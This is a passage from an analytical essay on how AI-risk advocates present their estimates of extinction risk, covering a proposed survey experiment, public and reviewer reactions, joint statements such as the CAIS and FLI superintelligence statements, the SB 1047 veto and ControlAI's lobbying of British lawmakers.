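| Disclosed | "I think the risk is 95 percent, but ten would be reason enough." | Nothing |
| Blunt | "I think the risk is 95 percent." | Nothing |

Participants would then rate the speaker's honesty and competence, say whether they supported the monitoring, and give their own estimate of the risk. Those in "exposed at 95" and "disclosed" would all know that she puts the risk at 95 percent, so comparing the two groups would show how much trust she loses when people learn this from a leaked email instead of from her. The "exposed at 15" group would show whether people simply dislike leaked emails. Comparing "blunt" with "undisclosed" would measure the damage from sounding extreme, and asking the "undisclosed"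 group whether she had avoided giving her own view would show how many people noticed.

Participants should also rate a second researcher who says only "at least ten percent". If people in "exposed at 95" trusted the second researcher less than people in "exposed at 15" did, the damage would have spread to that researcher, as the example of the ten advocates suggests.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

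2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people,

or roughly 2,000 for all five. That is fewer than half as many as van der Bles and colleagues recruited for their online experiments.

### Reactions to blunt claims

Until someone runs such an experiment, most of the evidence consists of anecdotes. Soares has reported that national security professionals endorsed his and Yudkowsky's book despite its title, and takes this as a sign that serious people respond well to blunt warnings. The endorsements show that such a title doesn't deter everyone with a reputation to protect. But publishers print only praise, and nobody outside the project knows how many people declined or never replied. People may also endorse the book without being as confident as Soares and Yudkowsky. Collier notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended it while being much less certain of its main claim.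 There is no way to know whether a more cautious book would have attracted more endorsements or fewer.

Soares has also said elected officials were receptive to blunt warnings in ways that surprised onlookers. One commenter replied that Washington had become more open to the subject almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares agreed this was part of the reason, but said congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, which was one reason he thought the world was ready for the book. His account is first-hand, but he was judging his own meetings, and officials are often polite to visitors they don't believe.

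Some sympathisers fear the opposite. In an online discussion about how MIRI should communicate, a commenter warned a member of its staff that a probability of doom above 99.9 percent "sounds crazy", and that emphasising it was the best way to harm MIRI's credibility. The commenter wanted MIRI to say that experts disagree so widely that nobody can know whether superintelligence would be safe. The staff member thought that saying "we're really not sure" would be dishonest for people who are sure. The commenter answered that "we" could mean humanity, and later admitted exaggerating MIRI's tone, since Yudkowsky hadn't used such an extreme figure for some time.

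The public may find predictions of extinction less outlandish than the commenter supposed. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). An advocate's main problem with many of these voters may be indifference, which quoting a lower probability is unlikely to change.

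Reviewers who already worried about AI were harder to please. Collier objected to the "absolute certainty of AI doom" in the book, although its authors say that the title doesn't express complete certainty. Collier thought the book's biggest weakness was that its authors hadn't changed their views in response to new evidence. Collier also complained that they hardly defend the premise that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it, although their confidence seemed to depend on it. Yudkowsky denied that his arguments need this premise. Transformer's *Book Review* also found too many poorly supported assumptions, but considered the style a bigger problem. The reviewer called the writing "unbearably smug" and thought that it didn't project competence, which mattered more because the book was asking for such drastic policies.

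Lowering the authors' near-certainty to ten percent would not by itself have satisfied either reviewer. Collier would still have found the argument about sudden progress missing, and Transformer's reviewer would still have disliked the prose. An advocate who quotes a lower number because of reviews like these may be addressing the wrong problem.

### Reactions to modest numbers

Ten percent can sound extreme too. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the writer Cal Newport was more shocked by Evan Hubinger's "more than ten percent" than by the resignation that had prompted it. Axios explained that researchers inside a lab may use ten percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. An advocate who chooses the figure to sound moderate may therefore be less candid without sounding moderate to most people.

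Hubinger also faced suspicion because of his employer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. MIRI doesn't sell AI, so that suspicion doesn't fit its staff, and they may be able to state high estimates with less damage to their credibility than an Anthropic employee.

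Listeners may also suspect a trick, as in Pascal's mugging, when an advocate says that even a small chance would be enough. Soares thinks that people notice when campaigners talk about something other than what worries them most. He also expects that an official who hears only about milder dangers this year will be exasperated if the same campaigner returns next year to say that everyone is going to die. He is thinking mainly of campaigners who talk about AI-enabled bioweapons and never mention superintelligence, but an official who had heard only "at least ten percent" could feel the same way if the campaigner later said 95 percent. Soares gives no example of an official reacting this way.

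### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but it reached only the driveway gate. According to *On AI Doom*, the suspect was carrying a letter that made his intentions clear, and other documents in which he wrote that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. If that account is accurate, it shows what the suspect believed. Most people who hear or believe high estimates harm nobody, though, and the account doesn't show that hearing one made him violent.

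The blogger called the attack extreme but wrote that the suspect's beliefs were "not that far out of whack" with those of many leading voices in AI. The examples included Musk, who put the risk of disaster at 20 percent, and Amodei, who put it at 25. Someone who gives 25 percent thinks disaster probably won't happen, so the comparison attributes something close to the suspect's view to people who reject it. Musk and Amodei can object by pointing to the numbers they gave, but an advocate who has only ever said "at least ten percent" would find it harder to object.

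## Weighing the effect on alliances

People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree widely about how likely it is. Scott Alexander listed some of their estimates in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* (2023). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2 percent, MacAskill 3, the average person working on alignment about 30, and Yudkowsky apparently more than 90. They could still campaign together for a government to monitor the largest data centres, since monitoring is probably worth its cost whether the risk is 2 percent or 95. But they would need a text that all of them could honestly sign, and some confidence that their allies wouldn't use their names to support something else.

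### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement. In the form that interests him most, people agree on a particular outcome but not on the deeper reasons for it. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can vote for because they believe we have duties to nature itself, want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

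Sunstein also uses the term when people accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it, as when they know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators have often been able to create an agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety", and leaving others to decide what that means. AI campaigners can easily reach this sort of agreement and mistake it for agreement on a policy.

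Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI. They wanted researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those worried about far more capable systems. Both groups might want rules on military AI or disinformation, though for different reasons. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. The dispute over p(doom) fits that description, since months of argument hardly changed the forecasters' views in the 2022 tournament.

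Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because people who skip the argument about reasons may not know where their agreement ends. If a new safety technique persuades a moderate that the risk has fallen from 10 percent to 1, the moderate may leave a campaign for strict licensing, while an ally at 95 percent who doesn't trust the technique stays. They think the worst result would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which discourages people from arguing out their differences and produces no policy. They advise tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

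### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit, wanted to create common knowledge, so that researchers who took the danger seriously would learn how many others did, and everyone would know that everyone else had learned it too.

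The signatories included Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman, whose estimate Soares gives as 2 percent. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also signed. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, quotes Hendrycks as putting his p(doom) above 80 percent that year, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at 70 percent and thought that anyone below about 20 was being very unreasonable, although several of the other signatories, including Altman, were below that.

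They could all sign because the sentence contains no probability and proposes no particular law. Altman had criticised the pause letter two months earlier for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement had hardly more detail. But its demand was much smaller than the letter's. Even so, no leaders from Meta had signed when the center issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

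One commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an Alignment Forum post about the launch, correctly complained that the statement stopped just short of acknowledging a non-trivial probability of extinction. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it, so the signatures don't show that anybody accepts ten percent. The journalist from The Times assumed that the signatories share Soares's estimate, but the signatures certainly don't show that.

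### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement goes much further than the sentence about extinction. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it.

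Hinton and Soares both signed the superintelligence statement, though Soares's estimate of the risk is far higher. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Soares would have written a different statement but didn't want to quarrel over small differences. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter because its demands were too weak. Soares didn't have to accept weak demands, because the new statement calls for a prohibition and sets no date for lifting it.

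The signatories' reasons varied as much as those of Sunstein's conservationists. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several of them. Bengio wanted AI that cannot harm people, and he wanted the public to have a stronger say. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to companies that build AI to imitate people and make money from advertising.

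They also disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told the institute that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by a blogger at Continuations who had held off on earlier appeals, described it as a call for a pause. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doesn't think it asks for a pause at this time. Russell's description would look about right if scientists agreed next year that superintelligence was safe, but the prohibition would be permanent if they never agreed.

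Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defends the vagueness by pointing out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He was answering Dean Ball, who thought any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign" because it would require a global body with enormous power. Ball added that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about safety because he couldn't see how research would proceed under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, another signatory, who had imagined that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball.

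Tegmark offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he concludes that the statement separates people who want to race to superintelligence safely from those who don't want to race at all, whereas both groups had signed the sentence about extinction. But some people who refuse to sign may agree with it. Someone at a top company told Tegmark that they would have signed if they hadn't feared for their career. He therefore invites employees to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues do too.

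The institute's publicity shows why a moderate might hesitate. Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the institute's poll, 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else in his 95 percent, including people who wanted only ordinary regulation or had no opinion.

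### Losing control of the demand

A moderate who trusts the wording may still worry about what the alliance will do later. In the discussion of the 2023 statement, a commenter who put the risk at 70 percent argued that even someone at ten percent should accept a few years' delay. The commenter guessed that 2 percent of people die each year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by two percentage points. The true figure is about 0.75 percent, so a smaller reduction would be enough. Another commenter replied that someone at ten percent might worry about joining a coalition because they couldn't control how long the delay lasted.

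Some invented numbers show that this worry can be decisive. Suppose a moderate thinks a two-year pause would cut the risk from 10 percent to 7, and that safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. Two years of delay would cost the equivalent of 1.5 points, so the pause is worth having. But the moderate sees a 20 percent chance that the allies, once they have their pause, will stretch it to 20 years without making anyone safer. The expected delay is then

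0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 years,

which costs about 4.2 points, more than the three it saves. The moderate should stay out, even though the pause itself is a good idea. An ally who expected it to remove 20 points of risk would have no such difficulty. The moderate would have less to fear if superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, or if the demand included an end date.

One proposal from 2026 does have a date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 7.5 percentage points to break even, on the same generous assumption about deaths. Someone who starts from ten percent would have to think that the delay removed three-quarters of the risk. Because the proposal has a date, they can work that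 out before they join.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, another joint call from that year, attracted a broad coalition in March. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions the replacement of human workers, unaccountable power, dignity and liberty, but not extinction. Leaving out the disputed risk makes it easier for people to sign, but campaigners can't cite the signatures as evidence that the signatories fear extinction.

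### What the veto of SB 1047 proves

Allies who want the same law can also quarrel over how to argue for it. Soares describes SB 1047 as a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for regulation with teeth. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls that a friend who helped write the bill took its defeat as evidence that this advice was dead wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a more watered-down version might have passed.

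Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He thought politicians had seen the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal industry for the benefit of established companies, not as a response to a threat of extinction. He didn't blame them. People who really believed that everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, he argued, and such a modest demand made the warning seem "fishy".

The friend thinks the bill failed because it asked for too much, while Soares thinks it asked for too little to make the danger believable. Both theories predict the veto, and if it was equally likely under either, it gives no reason to prefer one. Soares accepts that the evidence didn't favor either view.

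He does point to remarks by Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. But neither could vote on a California bill, and politicians who dislike regulation might have said the same about a blunter one. The friend later found the endorsements of Soares's book surprising, but still wasn't sure SB 1047 should have been bolder. Blunt warnings that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

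We would learn more from the fate of a milder or blunter bill. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That supports the friend's view that a milder bill could pass, but AI had advanced in the meantime, so a blunter bill might have done better by then too. Soares also wanted politicians to take the threat of extinction seriously, and they could pass a mild bill without doing so.

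The suspicion Soares describes should fall mainly on people with high estimates. Someone who puts the risk at ten percent may sincerely think that reporting rules would catch careless companies and remove much of the danger. A person whose estimate is 95 percent can ask for the same rules, but she needs to explain that she considers them a first step, or the most that will pass. Otherwise listeners may reasonably wonder whether she believes her own warning.

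### Publishing the estimates or dividing the work

A mixed alliance could publish its demand with each member's estimate attached. It might announce, "Our estimates of the risk run from 2 to 95 percent, and all of us want governments to monitor the largest data centres." Readers could then see which members expect a catastrophe and which think it unlikely. But some executives who would sign a joint statement might refuse to publish a number. The members would also have to answer the same question, since an estimate for the next decade can't be compared with one that assumes somebody builds superintelligence.

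Ishual and colleagues, in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, suggest a looser approach, in which people sign any statement that contains nothing they think false and publish their caveats separately. They had circulated a statement among alignment researchers, mostly outside the leading labs, and some who agreed with it still declined to sign. Some disliked an ambiguous term or wanted their own concern included, while others didn't want the publicity or preferred to save their political influence for after a catastrophe. The looser approach is easier to organise, but most people who see the signatures will never see the caveats. One commenter thought Ishual and colleagues should have asked researchers what they would sign before drafting anything.

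Another strategy is to let some groups issue blunt warnings while others negotiate modest rules. In habryka and OliviaJ's *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ imagines colleagues recommending a "portfolio approach" to openness, and asks what the allocation should be. Her question is hard to answer without knowing whether blunt groups help moderate ones. Raemon thought Yudkowsky's demands made it easier for others to ask for less, but Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter weakened the better statement that followed it. Either way, dividing the work is honest only if people join the group that matches their beliefs.

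### ControlAI's briefings

Gabriel Alfour, who wrote the 2023 essay on lying with Connor Leahy, thinks campaigners spend too much time worrying about how they sound. He devised a lobbying campaign for the nonprofit ControlAI. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says campaigners have to get lawmakers' attention, inform them, persuade them to care and help them act. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest of these, because lawmakers already care about staying alive.

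He reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, in January 2026. Experts had warned him that politicians would not be willing to hear about these subjects, but quite a few evidently were.

A commenter found that only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons were on the list. The others on it were in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter searched for public remarks on AI by five of the 35 and found that only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence. Although Lake supports Alfour, his speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour dismisses that kind of work as a distraction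 in his essay.

Another commenter thought information might be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that lawmakers would need persuading before they passed a law that cost companies a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Getting 112 supporters is a reasonable start on that plan, but it doesn't show that blunt briefings work better than mild ones, because nobody gave similar lawmakers a mild one. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been the most receptive.

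Events later in 2026 support Alfour's point about information more than his point about persuasion. Axios reported in September that millions of people had only just discovered that researchers calculate the odds of extinction. Many of the American voters polled that summer thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but few of them called it a top issue.

His results are also weak evidence on whether campaigners should disclose a 95 percent estimate. Alfour told Clearer Thinking that AI will most likely "ruin everything", but his essay doesn't suggest that lawmakers had to agree with that to support the campaign. The evidence he shares with them most often is the 2023 statement on extinction, whose best-known signatories include Altman and Hinton. The campaigners therefore depend on moderates' names, even though they pride themselves on being blunt.

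### Complaints from both sides

Moderates complain that critics hold them responsible for claims and demands they never made. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents have for years used the letter "as a club" against anyone who suggests advanced AI might be dangerous, claiming that the person must have wanted a pause, which he says is usually false. Near-certain predictions cause similar trouble. When Shlegeris recommends Soares and Yudkowsky's book, he feels obliged to warn people that it is overblown. The blogger who wrote about the attack on Altman's home lumped Amodei's 25 percent together with the belief that extinction is nearly certain.

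Critics who merge these positions are mostly to blame for that. Advocates with high estimates share the blame when they present a moderate's signature as support for their own estimate. They can avoid this by saying that many of their allies think humanity will probably survive.

Ishual and colleagues complain that cautious allies make them look like a fringe. They expect opponents to call a ban a fringe view even if most independent experts would endorse something similar, and they think every expert who keeps quiet makes this easier. OliviaJ agrees that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but thinks accusations of lying and cowardice go too far. Since moving to Washington, OliviaJ has become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

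The complaint is fair when made against people who privately share the high estimate and let others be ridiculed for it, but not against people who actually put the risk at ten percent. Hinton may make Soares look extreme whenever he gives his own range, but that doesn't oblige him to give a higher one.
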